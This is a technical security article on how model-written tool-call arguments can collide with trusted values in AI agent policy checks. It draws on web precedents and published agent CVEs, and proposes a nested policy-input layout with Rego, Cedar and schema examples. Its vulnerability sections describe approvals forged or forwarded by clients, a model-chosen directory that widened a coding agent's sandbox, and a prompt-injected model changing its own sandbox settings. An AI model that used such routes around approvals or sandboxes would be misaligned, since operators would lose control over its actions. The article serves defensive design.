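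|---|---|---|
| Java servlets | First value | 90 |
| PHP | Last value | 500 |
| ASP.NET | All values, joined by commas | 90,500 |

The joined value may be the most troublesome, as some number parsers would read it as ninety thousand five hundred. It is also hard to filter, because a firewall that examines each value separately never checks the combined text the application receives. Carettoni and Di Paola listed bypassing input checks and firewall rules among the effects.

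No single fix works for every application, because repeated names have a legitimate use. A form with several ticked boxes, for example, often sends the same name once for each box. Each application therefore has to protect itself. It should encode every value it inserts into an address, which turns `&` into `%26` and keeps it inside the value, and it should reject a repeated name where it expects only one. Standard library functions for building addresses do the encoding automatically, but developers who join strings by hand have to remember to do it.

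An agent's policy check is in the same position as the firewall, so it should pass on the values it has read instead of the original text. Parameter pollution also raises a problem that a list of permitted argument names can't solve. Suppose the refund tool declares an argument called `reason` and puts its text in the URL it uses to call the shop's refund service. Every name in the tool call is permitted, but if the tool doesn't encode the text, the text could add a parameter that the refund service treats as a control field. The set of names that the model can write, *A*, then includes names it can create inside a value.

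### httpoxy

In this case, the operator of a web server and anyone who sent it a request could both set the same environment variable, `HTTP_PROXY`. Operators commonly use it to name a proxy, an intermediary through which the server's programs send their outgoing requests. Visitors' requests arrive with headers, which are named values such as the browser's preferred language. Under the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), an old standard for running programs behind a web server, each header becomes an environment variable with `HTTP_` in front of its name, so a header called `Proxy` becomes `HTTP_PROXY`.

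Some libraries for making web requests read that variable without checking where its value came from, so a visitor could choose the proxy for an application's outgoing requests. *A CGI application vulnerability for PHP, Go, Python and others* (Rowe, 2016) warned that the proxy would receive the full content of any request sent over unencrypted HTTP. On a server whose operator had not configured a proxy, this was a fill-in, because the visitor supplied a value the operator had left unset.

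The security team at Vend, a retail software company, disclosed the problem in July 2016. *httpoxy* (Scheirlinck et al., 2016) calls it "a simple namespace conflict", and Red Hat's *HTTPoxy* (2016) calls it a "variable name clash". The CGI standard worked as written, and `HTTP_PROXY` was a reasonable setting name in programs that didn't run under CGI.

For 15 years, each project that noticed the problem repaired its own code, but the shared names remained. Scheirlinck and colleagues recount that somebody reported the problem in a Perl library in March 2001, and its maintainers fixed it. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, fixed it a month later, except on Windows, where capitalisation doesn't matter in environment variable names. Ruby's developers noticed the danger in 2012 and avoided it. Users raised it on the mailing lists of two major web servers in 2013 and 2015. Then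 a Vend engineer found it in a live system, and the team discovered that PHP, Go and Python were all affected.

For immediate protection, Scheirlinck and colleagues recommended that operators remove or reject the `Proxy` header before it reaches any application. This was safe because no standard defines the header and browsers don't normally send it. As a more lasting fix, they recommended moving the operator's setting to a new variable, `CGI_HTTP_PROXY`, which no header can set because every variable made from a header begins with `HTTP_`.

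They also warned that deleting `HTTP_PROXY` from PHP's `$_SERVER` array doesn't fix the problem, because the same value is still available through `getenv()`. The separate arrays that PHP introduced in 2001 had not prevented the problem either, because `$_SERVER`, despite its name, contains request headers supplied by the visitor alongside values from the server.

Adding a prefix to every argument name prevents collisions only if no trusted name can begin with that prefix, as httpoxy illustrates. Suppose the shop's application flattens each tool call by putting the tool's short name before each argument, so that `amount` becomes `refund_amount`. If the application already stores a manager's decision as `refund_approved`, an argument called `approved` now collides with it, although the original names were different.

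### Prototype pollution in JavaScript

Most JavaScript objects inherit from a shared object called a prototype. When a program reads a property that an object doesn't have, it gets the prototype's value, if there is one. Only the program and its libraries are supposed to modify the prototype, while requests supply ordinary data. But a few property names, such as `__proto__` and `constructor`, lead from an ordinary object to its prototype, and input can contain those names.

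Code that merges nested input key by key, or uses a path from the input to decide where to write a value, can follow one of the special names and change the prototype instead of the intended object. MITRE catalogues this fault as *CWE-1321*, a narrower form of CWE-915. CVE Find's *CWE-1321 Detail* (2020) describes the result as attributes that "exist on every object". In MITRE's example for CWE-915, a short function that sets a value at a given path can make every object appear to have `isAdmin` set to true.

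GCVE's *Improperly Controlled Modification of Object Prototype Attributes ('Prototype Pollution')* lists defences that include freezing the prototype, which makes it impossible to change, and blocking the special names. MITRE's corrected function blocks three names by skipping them. MITRE says that such a list of forbidden names can eliminate the weakness, although its general advice is to prefer lists of permitted names. The exception is reasonable because the language defines the special names, so an application's developers can't add to them by accident.

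Skipping a name is weaker than refusing the input. MITRE's corrected function ignores the special part of the path but still writes `isAdmin` to the object it was given. This protects other objects, but if that object is a policy input, it now contains a field from an untrusted source. Every other function that merges input needs the same protection. JavaScript's `Map`, which stores names and values separately from inherited properties, is a more thorough solution. Programs can also create objects that have no prototype.

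This precedent shows that keeping arguments in their own sub-object, as advised earlier, is not always enough. Suppose the shop's application does that, but a logging library has already merged a tool call's arguments recursively and set `approved` to true on the shared prototype. Nobody has approved the refund, so the trusted object has no `approved` property of its own. The check therefore reads true from the prototype and allows the refund. The change lasts until the program restarts, so one tool call can affect later calls by other users. To prevent this, a JavaScript check should accept a trusted value only if it is the object's own property, which `Object.hasOwn` can test.

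### Which fixes lasted

Developers tried three kinds of fix in these cases: separating the namespaces, listing permitted names and blocking known bad names.

| Case | Fix | Kind of fix | How it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `register_globals` | A separate array for each source | Separation | In use since 2001, though `$_SERVER` still mixes sources |
| Mass assignment | `attr_protected` | Blocked names | Optional, often unused, and later replaced |
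| Mass assignment | Strong parameters | Permitted names | The Rails default since version 4.0 |
| Parameter pollution | Encoding of inserted values | Separation | Reliable, but each application has to do it |
| httpoxy | Removal of the `Proxy` header | Blocked name | A good stopgap, needed on every server |
| httpoxy | `CGI_HTTP_PROXY` | Separation | Holds as long as no program under CGI trusts the old name |
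| Prototype pollution | Refusal of special keys | Blocked names | Works only in the functions that include it |
| Prototype pollution | `Map`, or objects without a prototype | Separation | Holds wherever developers use it |

Blocking worked best when there were very few bad names and someone else had defined them, as with one unused header or the special keys of a language. An application's trusted names are different because developers keep adding to them. Homakov suggested that Rails could at least block some obvious attributes, such as a record's creation date. That would have helped, but no framework could have included a list of every attribute that was sensitive in a particular application.

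A list of permitted names also needs upkeep, but mistakes in it are easier to find than mistakes in a list of blocked names. If a developer forgets to permit a new field, a feature stops working and a user complains, whereas everything appears to work when a developer forgets to block one.

Separation seems to have lasted best, since it doesn't require anyone to predict names. It failed when it was incomplete, as in `$_SERVER`, or when code put the sources back together, as `extract` can. Five famous failures are not a representative sample of software, so they don't show how often each kind of fix fails. But they allow a comparison within each case, and in PHP and Rails the default mattered at least as much as the kind of fix. Many applications remained vulnerable while PHP's separate arrays and Rails' `attr_accessible` were available, and safer behaviour became normal only when it was the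 default.

### Where the comparison with web forms fails

A web form has a fixed set of fields. The Rails developer who permits a name and an age usually knows the form, the record and which attributes the application sets itself. An agent's tools, however, may be added at run time. For example, an application that connects to a Model Context Protocol server gets a list of tools from that server, which can change the list later. The tools' developers, who may work for another company, choose the argument names.

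A list of permitted names is therefore weaker protection for an agent than for a form. If the application builds the list from each tool's schema, a new tool can declare an argument called `role` or `approved`, perhaps for a good reason, and the list will permit it. A flat policy input could then gain a collision without any change to the application's code. Separate namespaces avoid this problem even if nobody has seen the new tool's argument names.

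Browsers send the fields that a page contains, so an extra field called `user_id` strongly suggests that someone has tampered with the request. An extra argument in a tool call is much weaker evidence of an attack, because models sometimes invent arguments. The application should still refuse the call, but it makes sense to return an error that names the undeclared argument so that the model can try again without it.

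## Cases reported in AI agent software

Public databases list several vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in which an untrusted source could set a control field in agent software. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 calculate scores differently, so scores are only comparable within a version. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also records whether it knows of any exploitation. Two cases from 2026 closely match routes described earlier, forwarding a whole parameter object and automatic binding.

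### OpenClaw forwarded an approval field

OpenClaw is a personal AI assistant that can run commands on its users' machines. Its gateway accepts requests from clients, such as a paired phone or laptop, and passes them to node hosts, the machines where the commands run. A node host can require approval before it runs a command.

Before version 2026.2.14 of OpenClaw, a client could skip the node host's approval process. According to the vendor's advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026), the gateway forwarded the client's parameters without removing the fields that OpenClaw used internally for approvals. If those fields indicated approval, the node host skipped the process, even if the client had written them.

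The client seems to have filled in a missing approval rather than overwritten a recorded refusal, since the advisory doesn't mention any such refusal.

An attacker first had to authenticate to the gateway, for example with a leaked gateway token or the token of a paired device with write permission. They could then run any command on a connected node host that supported remote commands, which might be a developer's workstation or a server. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) scores the vulnerability 9.4 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.9 under CVSS 3.1, both critical, and classifies it as CWE-863 (incorrect authorization).

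CISA recorded the exploitation status as "none" on March 9, 2026, four days after the CVE record appeared, so that status is weak evidence about later attacks. But the same record includes an automated forecast, dated November 13, of about a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

The advisory describes three changes to the gateway:

1. It removes approval fields from the client's input.
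2. It adds them back only if the request refers to a valid approval record and its context matches that record. Each approval belongs to the device that requested it, so another client can't reuse it.
3. It forwards only a fixed list of permitted parameters.

The first change alone would have stopped the reported bypass, but it would probably also have broken legitimate approvals, because the node host still needs to know that someone has approved a command. The second change gets that information from the gateway's record instead of the client. The third is for "preventing future control-field smuggling", according to the advisory. The first change blocks specific names, so it would miss any control field added to the node host later.

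### Open WebUI exposed an internal flag

Open WebUI is a self-hosted platform that gives an organisation's users access to language models. An administrator can restrict a model to certain users, perhaps because it is expensive. This check controls who may use a model rather than whether a tool call may run, but an untrusted source could turn it off in much the same way.

The server's own code sometimes calls the chat function again to reach an underlying model that the user already has permission to use. To avoid repeating the access check, the developers gave the function a parameter, false by default, that skips it. The same function also handled requests from users, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2758* (2026) explains that FastAPI, the web framework, automatically let those requests set the parameter. Any logged-in user could therefore skip the check and use a restricted model through the server's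 own connection.

The `approved` parameter of the shop's `may_refund` function has the same weakness.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-45365* (2026) rates the flaw 5.4 (medium) under CVSS 3.1 and classifies it as CWE-285, improper authorization. CISA lists its status as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept is public but CISA knows of no attacks.

The developers fixed the fault in version 0.8.11, released in March 2026, one day after they received the report. They removed the flag from the function's parameters, and the function now reads it from a separate object attached to the request. Only code inside the server process can write to that object. FastAPI ignores the old name if a request still contains it.

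This fix separates the two sources, so it doesn't depend on a list of names. But it covers only this flag, so a developer who later adds another internal flag as an ordinary parameter could create the same fault.

### What the two cases have in common

In both products, developers intended the control field to let trusted code signal to other code that a check had already happened or didn't need to happen again. But trusted and untrusted callers used the same interface, and the receiving code didn't determine which of them had set the field.

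In Open WebUI, a reviewer could see the flag in the parameter list of a function that handled web requests. The mistake in OpenClaw was spread across two programs, because the gateway forwarded the field and a separate program trusted it.

That distance also helps explain why the fixes differ. Open WebUI's trusted caller runs in the same process as the function it calls, so it can pass the flag through memory that no request can reach. OpenClaw has to send an approval from the gateway to another program, so the approval field must travel with the request, and the gateway has to make sure that only it can set that field.

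The CVSS 3.1 scores of 9.9 and 5.4 differ because the checks protected different things. Running any command on someone's computer is much worse than using a restricted model. The scores therefore aren't evidence that forwarding is more dangerous than automatic binding.

In both records, the untrusted input came from an authenticated client, not a model. The cases show that this fault occurs in agent platforms, but they don't show a model triggering it, either by accident or on an attacker's instructions.

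### Callers that set their own limits

Two more OpenClaw vulnerabilities involved values that a caller should not have controlled. One is a clear override of the workspace boundary, which can confine an agent to a folder. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33573* (2026), versions before 2026.3.11 let an authenticated operator with write permission supply values that replaced this boundary, then read or change files and run commands elsewhere on the machine. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27285* (2026) describes the fix, which makes the gateway enforce the configured boundary regardless of what the caller supplies.

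The other case concerned the caller's permissions. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026), before version 2026.3.12 a client that connected with a shared token or a password could declare its own elevated permissions, and the server didn't tie them to any information it held about the client. In the shop example, this would be like letting support workers type their own role when they log in. Keeping the tool's arguments in a separate sub-object would not have helped, because the supposedly trusted role would have come from the user.

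### Values supplied through tool calls

Two other records come closer to the case at issue here, in which a model-supplied argument displaces a trusted value.

The first case concerns a user's identity. OpenClaw can suspend, remove or ban members of a server on Discord, a chat service. GCVE's *GHSA-WH94-P5M6-MR7J* (2026) reports that "in tool-driven flows", OpenClaw decided whether to allow these actions using a sender identity from the request's parameters, when it should have used the identity held by the running program. A user who wasn't an administrator could therefore request these actions by posing as somebody else. This worked only where the operator had enabled moderation and the bot had the necessary Discord permissions.

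The phrase "tool-driven flows" suggests that the false identity could have been an argument in a tool call, which a model would normally write. But the advisory describes the user falsifying it and doesn't mention the model. The advisory is therefore good evidence that an agent platform read a user's identity from an untrusted source, and weaker evidence that a model's argument displaced that identity. The fix uses the trusted sender identity and adds a check for the specific Discord permission each action needs. *CVE-2026-27484*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the fixed version as 2026.2.18.

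The second record explicitly identifies the model as the source of the value. It concerns Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer inside a sandbox that restricts what it can change. The sandbox is supposed to limit writing to the folder where the user started the session. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532* reports that, in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the folder where the sandbox allowed writing. If the model chose a directory outside the user's folder, Codex could then write there. The fault didn't affect the separate restriction on network access.

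It is normal for a coding model to choose the working directory, which is where a command starts. The mistake was to use the same value as a security boundary. Like `role` in the invented `add_staff` tool, the directory apparently had two meanings, where the command starts and where writing is allowed.

In version 0.39.0, OpenAI changed Codex to base the boundary on the folder where the user started the session. Codex also converts paths to a standard form before checking them, so that it doesn't treat two spellings of one path as different places. A list of permitted argument names would not have prevented the problem, because the model was allowed to supply a working directory.

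The record shows that a value the model wrote could replace one the user had set, and that the sandbox then enforced the wrong limit. It doesn't describe the code in enough detail to show whether the two values shared a name. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) lists CISA's exploitation status as "none" in September 2025, so this flaw too was found and fixed with no recorded attack.

### Forged approvals and changed settings

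Some vulnerabilities produce a similar result without a name collision. In OpenClaw before version 2026.4.20, a prompt-injected model could change settings meant to be under the operator's control, including the sandbox policy and which plugins were active. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), the model needed access to an owner-only tool, whose guard didn't cover all the sensitive settings. The vulnerability scored 6.0 under CVSS 4.0.

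In this case, the model could change the trusted value itself, so it didn't need to imitate one. Even if the policy input had kept model-supplied arguments and trusted values in separate namespaces, the check would have received the altered setting as trusted. OpenClaw's fix blocks the model from changing a broader set of settings. It appears to do this with a longer list of blocked names, which would have to be kept up to date.

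Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, had a similar flaw in how it handled approvals. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), somebody who could add or change events in the session history could forge the confirmation for a tool call and make the tool run without authorization. The vulnerability scored 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. Again, the program looked for the approval in a place without making sure that only a trusted source could write there.

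In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, compares the ADK problems with flaws in software from AWS and Vercel. Researchers presented all of them at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. In these cases, the software accepted what looked like a model's tool call without establishing where it came from, and sometimes the model had never run. The attackers needed different kinds of access, from an authenticated remote request at AWS to code already running inside a sandbox at Vercel. The fixes made the software check for evidence from a trusted source, since anyone with the right access could produce data in the right format.

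In these flaws, the software treated someone else's data as the model's output, which is almost the reverse of treating a model-supplied argument as a trusted value. They are still relevant to policy checks, because a check has to verify who wrote the tool call as well as who wrote the approval.

### How much public evidence there is

Leaving out those neighbouring faults, six vulnerabilities fit the description of an untrusted source setting a value that controls a check:

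| Vulnerability | Value the untrusted source could set | Writer named in the record | Score (CVSS 4.0 unless marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28466, OpenClaw | Approval | Authenticated client | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-22172, OpenClaw | Caller's permissions | Authenticated client | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-33573, OpenClaw | Workspace boundary | Authenticated operator | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-59532, Codex CLI | Sandbox boundary | Model | 8.6 |
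| CVE-2026-27484, OpenClaw | Sender's identity | User who is not an administrator | 2.3 |
| CVE-2026-45365, Open WebUI | Flag that skips the check | Authenticated user | 5.4 (CVSS 3.1) |

The Codex case is the only one in which the model is reported to have written the value. No public advisory appears to describe exactly what happens with the refund tool, where an argument written by the model replaces the user's role in a policy input. Four of the six cases come from OpenClaw. It may have been unusually prone to this mistake, or more people may have been looking for mistakes in it, and there isn't enough information in the advisories to tell which.

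*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) is the best wider survey. It examined 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language models or related software. It found no new class of coding weakness specific to these systems. The most common classes were code injection, with 24 cases, and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) and command injection, with 22 each.

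The survey's figures can't show how common name collisions are, because no weakness class corresponds to the fault. The records for five of the six cases above list five different main classes (CWE-863, CWE-285, CWE-668, CWE-862 and CWE-20). None of these is among the ten most common in the survey, and each also covers many unrelated mistakes. A search for CWE-915, MITRE's class for mass assignment, would miss all five cases, even though the Open WebUI fault in particular closely resembles mass assignment.

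The advisories' standard fields also don't show whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues had to examine 133 software packages by hand to find the ones related to language models. A weakness class describes the faulty code, not how a harmful value reached it. Two advisories could both be labeled "incorrect authorization" even if a person wrote the false value in one case and a model wrote it in the other.

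Many collisions would probably never reach these databases. An advisory normally covers a product that other people install or use, and identifies the safe version. If a shop finds that its own refund agent lets model-supplied arguments overwrite session values, it can quickly fix the code and has little reason to publish anything. Wysopal makes a related point about dependency scanners, which warn developers about known vulnerabilities in the packages they use. A scanner can identify a package and its version, but it can't detect whether an application passes untrusted data to a part of that package that expects trusted data.

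The small number of advisories is therefore only weak evidence that the fault is rare, but there is no good evidence that it is common.

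## Laying out the policy input so that names cannot collide

Open WebUI's fix covers one flag, and OpenClaw's depends partly on a list of permitted parameters. A team building a new policy check can choose a layout in which no argument, whatever its name, can end up where a rule looks for a trusted value. The work has eight steps:

1. List every name the rules read and who may write it.
2. Put all model-supplied arguments in one sub-object.
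3. Put each trusted value in its own typed field outside that sub-object.
4. Refuse arguments that the tool's schema doesn't declare.
5. Reject rule files that refer to unknown names.
6. Deny the call if a required trusted value is missing.
7. Make the policy input read-only once it is complete.
8. Run the tool with exactly the arguments that the check read.

Keeping the arguments separate from the trusted values removes the collision. The remaining steps deal with mistakes that this layout can't prevent, such as a misspelled name in a rule, and with later code that might mix the two again.

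### Listing the names

The list starts from the rules, because a name matters to the check only if a rule reads it. Suppose the shop now allows a refund only if the order belongs to the user's own shop. Above $100, the user must also be a manager or have a manager's recorded approval. This rule reads six values:

| Path | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| `tool` | The application, after matching the model's choice to a real function |
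| `user.role` | The application, from the login session |
| `user.tenant` | The application, from the login session |
| `order.tenant` | The application, from the order database |
| `approval.status` | The application, from its record of managers' decisions |
| `arguments.amount` | The model |

The application looks up the order's tenant using the order number in the tool call, so the model determines which order is looked up but can't change the tenant stored for that order in the database. The order's tenant is safe to use if the rule compares it with a value the model can't influence, such as the user's tenant.

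Agent Assembly's *Policy YAML Reference*, the documentation for a gateway that controls agents' actions, has such a list. Its 26 entries cover the variables that a rule may use to decide whether an action needs human approval, and give the source of each. Fields from a tool call's arguments have the prefix `args.`, so `args.path` is an argument, while plain `path` is the path of a file that the agent wants to access.

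The prefix identifies arguments, but a variable without it may still hold an untrusted value. For example, `command` holds a command line that the agent wants to run, which a model has usually written. A team's own list of variables should therefore have a column for who writes each value, even if the names look clear. Text that tools return also needs its own place, and Agent Assembly puts it under `tool_result`.

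### The refund rule in nested form

For the $180 refund, the policy input now looks like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "user": { "role": "support", "tenant": "north" },
  "order": { "tenant": "north" },
  "approval": { "status": "none" },
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4471", "amount": 180 }
}
```

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine. Its rules, in a language named Rego, read a JSON document under the name `input`. The shop's rule would be:

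```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.order.tenant == input.user.tenant
    amount_ok
}

amount_ok if input.arguments.amount <= 100
amount_ok if input.user.role == "manager"
amount_ok if input.approval.status == "approved"
```

All three lines inside the braces must hold, but `amount_ok` holds if any one of its three conditions does. This refund is over $100, the user isn't a manager and nobody has approved it, so the rule denies it. If the model adds an argument named `role`, it appears at `input.arguments.role`, which the rule never reads.

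The `add_staff` tool also works with this layout. A rule about who may create managers can compare `input.user.role`, the role of the person asking, with `input.arguments.role`, the role of the new employee.

Trusted fields should have narrow types. In the shop, `approval.status` can only be "none", "approved" or "refused". If it were free text, Python or JavaScript code that only tested whether the field was empty would treat the text "false" as an approval.

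### Closing the argument schema

An undeclared argument can't reach a trusted path in this layout, but it can still do harm if the application forwards it to a service that trusts a field of that name. The application should therefore refuse it. In JSON Schema, the usual format for declaring a tool's arguments, an object may contain undeclared properties unless its schema forbids them, as the last setting here does:

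```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This is a list of permitted names, like strong parameters in Rails. The `additionalProperties` setting applies to one object at a time, so if the tool also took a nested `customer` object, that object would need its own. Without the minimum, a refund of −$500 would pass a check for amounts below $100.

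The application itself has to validate each call against the schema, because sending the schema to the model makes correct arguments more likely but doesn't guarantee them. If a tool from another company's server comes with an open schema, the application can apply a stricter copy. Somebody must then update the copy when the tool changes, but a forgotten update causes a refused call, which users will notice. If a tool needs free-form names, the developer can confine them to a single declared argument such as `labels`.

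Checks on individual fields don't replace a closed schema. ai-tool-guard's *Argument Validation* describes a TypeScript library whose guards inspect arguments before the policy rules run. Each guard normally examines one named field, so a guard on `amount` doesn't check any extra arguments. To reject those, a developer can use a guard that receives the whole object. Most of the built-in guards also accept a missing field, so the schema needs to list the required arguments too.

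### Rejecting rules that refer to unknown names

A rule can refer to a name that no code sets, perhaps because of a typo. If the rule grants permission, it stops working and somebody complains, but a rule meant to block something never applies and probably nobody notices. Comparing every name in a rule file with the team's list catches the mistake in both kinds of rule before the file takes effect.

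Agent Assembly makes this comparison for its approval conditions. When the gateway loads the file, it reports any unknown variable as an error and suggests a correction if the name is close to a real one. An earlier draft of the documentation shows the need for this check, because it used the condition `call_count > 10` although the engine has no variable with that name. Elsewhere in the file, an unrecognised setting has no effect and causes only a warning, and the documentation advises treating such warnings as bugs.

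Agent Assembly resolves names after the `args.` prefix only at run time. A path that doesn't resolve counts as false, so a condition that requires approval when `args.amount` exceeds 100 won't require it if the amount is missing or the rule's author misspelled the name.

AWS can catch misspelled argument names earlier, when a policy is created. Its AgentCore service uses rules written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, and generates a Cedar schema from the tools' declarations. According to AWS's *CreatePolicy*, the service validates each new policy against that schema, which lists the available tools, their parameters and the expected types. A rule that refers to `context.input.amuont` would therefore fail validation before it could affect any call.

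The list of valid names may also depend on where a rule runs. Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference* describes an agent gateway with one input structure for general traffic rules and another for MCP tools. A rule copied from one to the other could refer to a path that doesn't exist there, so a team with several input structures should validate each rule against the structure it will receive.

### When a trusted value is missing

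With separate sub-objects, the model can't fill in a missing trusted value. The result then depends on how the rule handles missing values. In the shop's Rego rule, a line that refers to a missing value fails, and the default denies the refund. If the rule had listed reasons to deny and allowed everything else, it might have allowed the refund because a missing role matched none of those reasons.

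The same thing can happen in Cedar, which allows a request only if a `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* contains a sample `forbid` policy that stops gold and platinum customers from processing refunds below $500. The policy first checks whether the user's login data includes a customer tier. If the tier is missing, the `forbid` doesn't apply, so another policy can still permit the refund.

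A fallback value for missing data can also either block a call or allow it. Two sample guards in ai-tool-guard's documentation read a list from the user's attributes. The domain guard treats a missing list of allowed web domains as empty and blocks every domain. The region guard applies no restriction when the list of allowed regions is missing, which is intentional according to a comment in the code. Either choice can be reasonable, but a missing list looks the same whether nobody configured it or a lookup failed to return it.

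Two missing values can match each other. Suppose a guest with no tenant asks about an old order whose record has no tenant either, and the application writes null in both fields. Null equals null in Python, JavaScript and Rego, so the order appears to belong to the guest's shop.

Before any rule runs, the application should check the required trusted values and deny the call if one is absent, null or of the wrong type. Where having no value is normal, the application should record that explicitly, such as by setting an approval's status to "none" until a manager decides, or a guest's role to "guest". A missing field then always indicates a fault, so the application should also alert an operator.

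### Running the call that the check allowed

A decision applies only to the values that the check read. A plugin, a retry handler or a queue for human approval may alter them afterwards, so the application should make the policy input read-only as soon as it is complete. A frozen dataclass in Python prevents reassignment of its fields, but a dictionary inside one of those fields can still change. JavaScript's `Object.freeze` has the same limit. The application therefore has to freeze every level, or give other components copies and keep the original private.

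The application should also parse the tool call only once and pass the resulting values to both the check and the tool, so that no second parser can interpret the call differently.

Any trusted value the tool needs should come in a second parameter, as in `issue_refund(arguments, user)`. If a remote service expects one flat object, the code can build it field by field:

```python
body = {
    "order_id": arguments["order_id"],
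    "amount":   arguments["amount"],
    "tenant":   user["tenant"],
}
```

A reviewer can tell where each value comes from, and no other argument gets through.

Some gateways deliberately rewrite arguments, for example to remove personal data. Posta's *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* describes how agentgateway, a gateway for agent traffic, can send each call to an outside policy server. The server can return changed parameters, and the tool receives those instead of the originals. Several servers can be chained, so that each receives the changes made by the servers before it. The shop's refund check should run after any server that rewrites arguments, because otherwise it might approve a different amount from the one the tool pays.

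The operator of agentgateway configures values such as the tenant in a `metadata` setting, separate from the call's parameters. By default, the gateway rejects a call if the policy server is unreachable or returns an invalid answer.

### Comparing the layouts

Nesting is one of four common ways to combine arguments with trusted values. They differ most in what happens when somebody adds a name later:

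| Layout | What it stops | What it costs | A tool gains an argument | The application gains a trusted field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in their own sub-object | Override and fill-in | Longer paths, and a rewrite of any flat rules | No new collision | No new collision |
| A prefix on every argument name | Override and fill-in, if no trusted name starts with the prefix | A renaming step that all components must share | No new collision | A collision if the new name starts with the prefix |
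| Reserved names in a flat mapping | Override and fill-in, for names on the list | Upkeep of the list, and names that tools can't use | A refused call if the list contains the new name | A possible collision until somebody adds the name to the list |
| Trusted values merged last | Override, on calls where the trusted value is present | Very little | The check loses the argument if a trusted value has its name | Fill-in on any call that leaves the field unset |

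Nesting is the best default because tool authors and rule authors can each add names without consulting the other. It fails if later code flattens the input or merges the sub-objects, so those operations deserve attention in a review.

AWS has already benefited from nesting the tool's arguments in `context.input`. Cedar evaluates each call by itself, but in mid-2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood translates such a condition into a field in Cedar's `context` and fills it from a record of past events. The arguments are one level below that field, so they can't collide with it. If they had been directly under `context`, AWS would have needed a field name that no customer's tool was using for an argument.

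Reserved names are more useful for an existing system with many flat rules. When a new tool uses a reserved name, the application refuses its calls, so someone soon notices the conflict. A new trusted field is more dangerous, because everything still seems to work if nobody adds it to the reserved list. Reserving a whole prefix reduces this risk. The application gives every trusted name the prefix and refuses any argument whose name starts with it, so a new trusted field is protected as soon as it is added. If any component that reads the input ignores capitalization or other spelling differences, the comparison must ignore them too.

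Teleport, a company that sells access-control software, shows a related design. A program takes the user's identity and roles from a login token and writes them into the tool call's arguments as `_teleport_user` and `_teleport_roles`. It sets both names on every call, using "unknown" if the token names no user, so the model can neither override these values nor fill in missing ones on a call that passes through the program. Because the trusted values are in the arguments object, an application with a closed schema would have to validate the model's arguments before the program adds these values.

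Merging trusted values last is a reasonable emergency fix for an override, because it may take only one line of code. As a permanent design, it is the weakest of the four because it doesn't prevent fill-in.

### Other published formats

Several other published formats keep arguments separate from trusted values. OpenAI's *ToolInputGuardrailData* lists what the Agents SDK passes to a guardrail function, which developers can attach to a tool to check its input. ai-tool-guard's *Conversation-Aware Policies* shows the structure of the input to its rules. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* explains how Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, presents a tool call to Cedar.

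| Format | Tool name | Arguments | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Policy Specification | `tool_name` | `arguments` | `metadata`, `calling_message` |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | `name`, inside `toolCall` | `arguments`, inside `toolCall` | `agent`, `context` |
| ai-tool-guard | `toolName` | `args` | `userAttributes`, `conversation`, `dryRun` |
| Strands Agents with Cedar | The action | `context.input` | The principal, `context.session` |
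| AgentCore with Cedar | The action | `context.input` | The principal and its tags |

Some of these formats use common field names. In Agent Policy Specification, the model's message has a `role` field whose value is always "assistant". In OpenAI's format, the tool call has a `status` field for the state of the call. These fields are unrelated to the user's role or the status of an approval. Each field's position in the structure shows what it describes, but a program that flattened the structure would lose that information.

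The formats differ in which trusted values they have fields for. Agent Policy Specification requires an agent ID, a session ID and a timestamp in its metadata, but defines no field for the user's role or for an approval. The shop would have to extend the format or look those values up using the session ID. ai-tool-guard accepts any user attributes. Before each evaluation, it also calls a function supplied by the developer to fetch facts about the session, such as the number of earlier failures. Without that function, `conversation` is undefined, and each rule that uses it needs its own fallback.

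AgentCore's format is stricter. AWS stores the facts from the user's login token as tags on the principal, the entity that represents the user. A simpler version of the refund rule, without the order's tenant or the approval, would look like this in Cedar:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
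)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 100 ||
  (principal.hasTag("role") && principal.getTag("role") == "manager")
};
```

The role and the amount have unrelated paths, so an argument can't replace the role.

The full refund rule would not fit this format. AWS doesn't let policies read custom attributes of the user or, with a few exceptions, any context apart from `context.input`. Time is one exception, since AWS's *Policy authoring guide* uses `context.system.now` for rules about dates. The format has no field for the shop that owns an order, so the refund tool would have to check which shop owns it. Dogwood may help with approvals, because its rules can require an earlier event in the same session.

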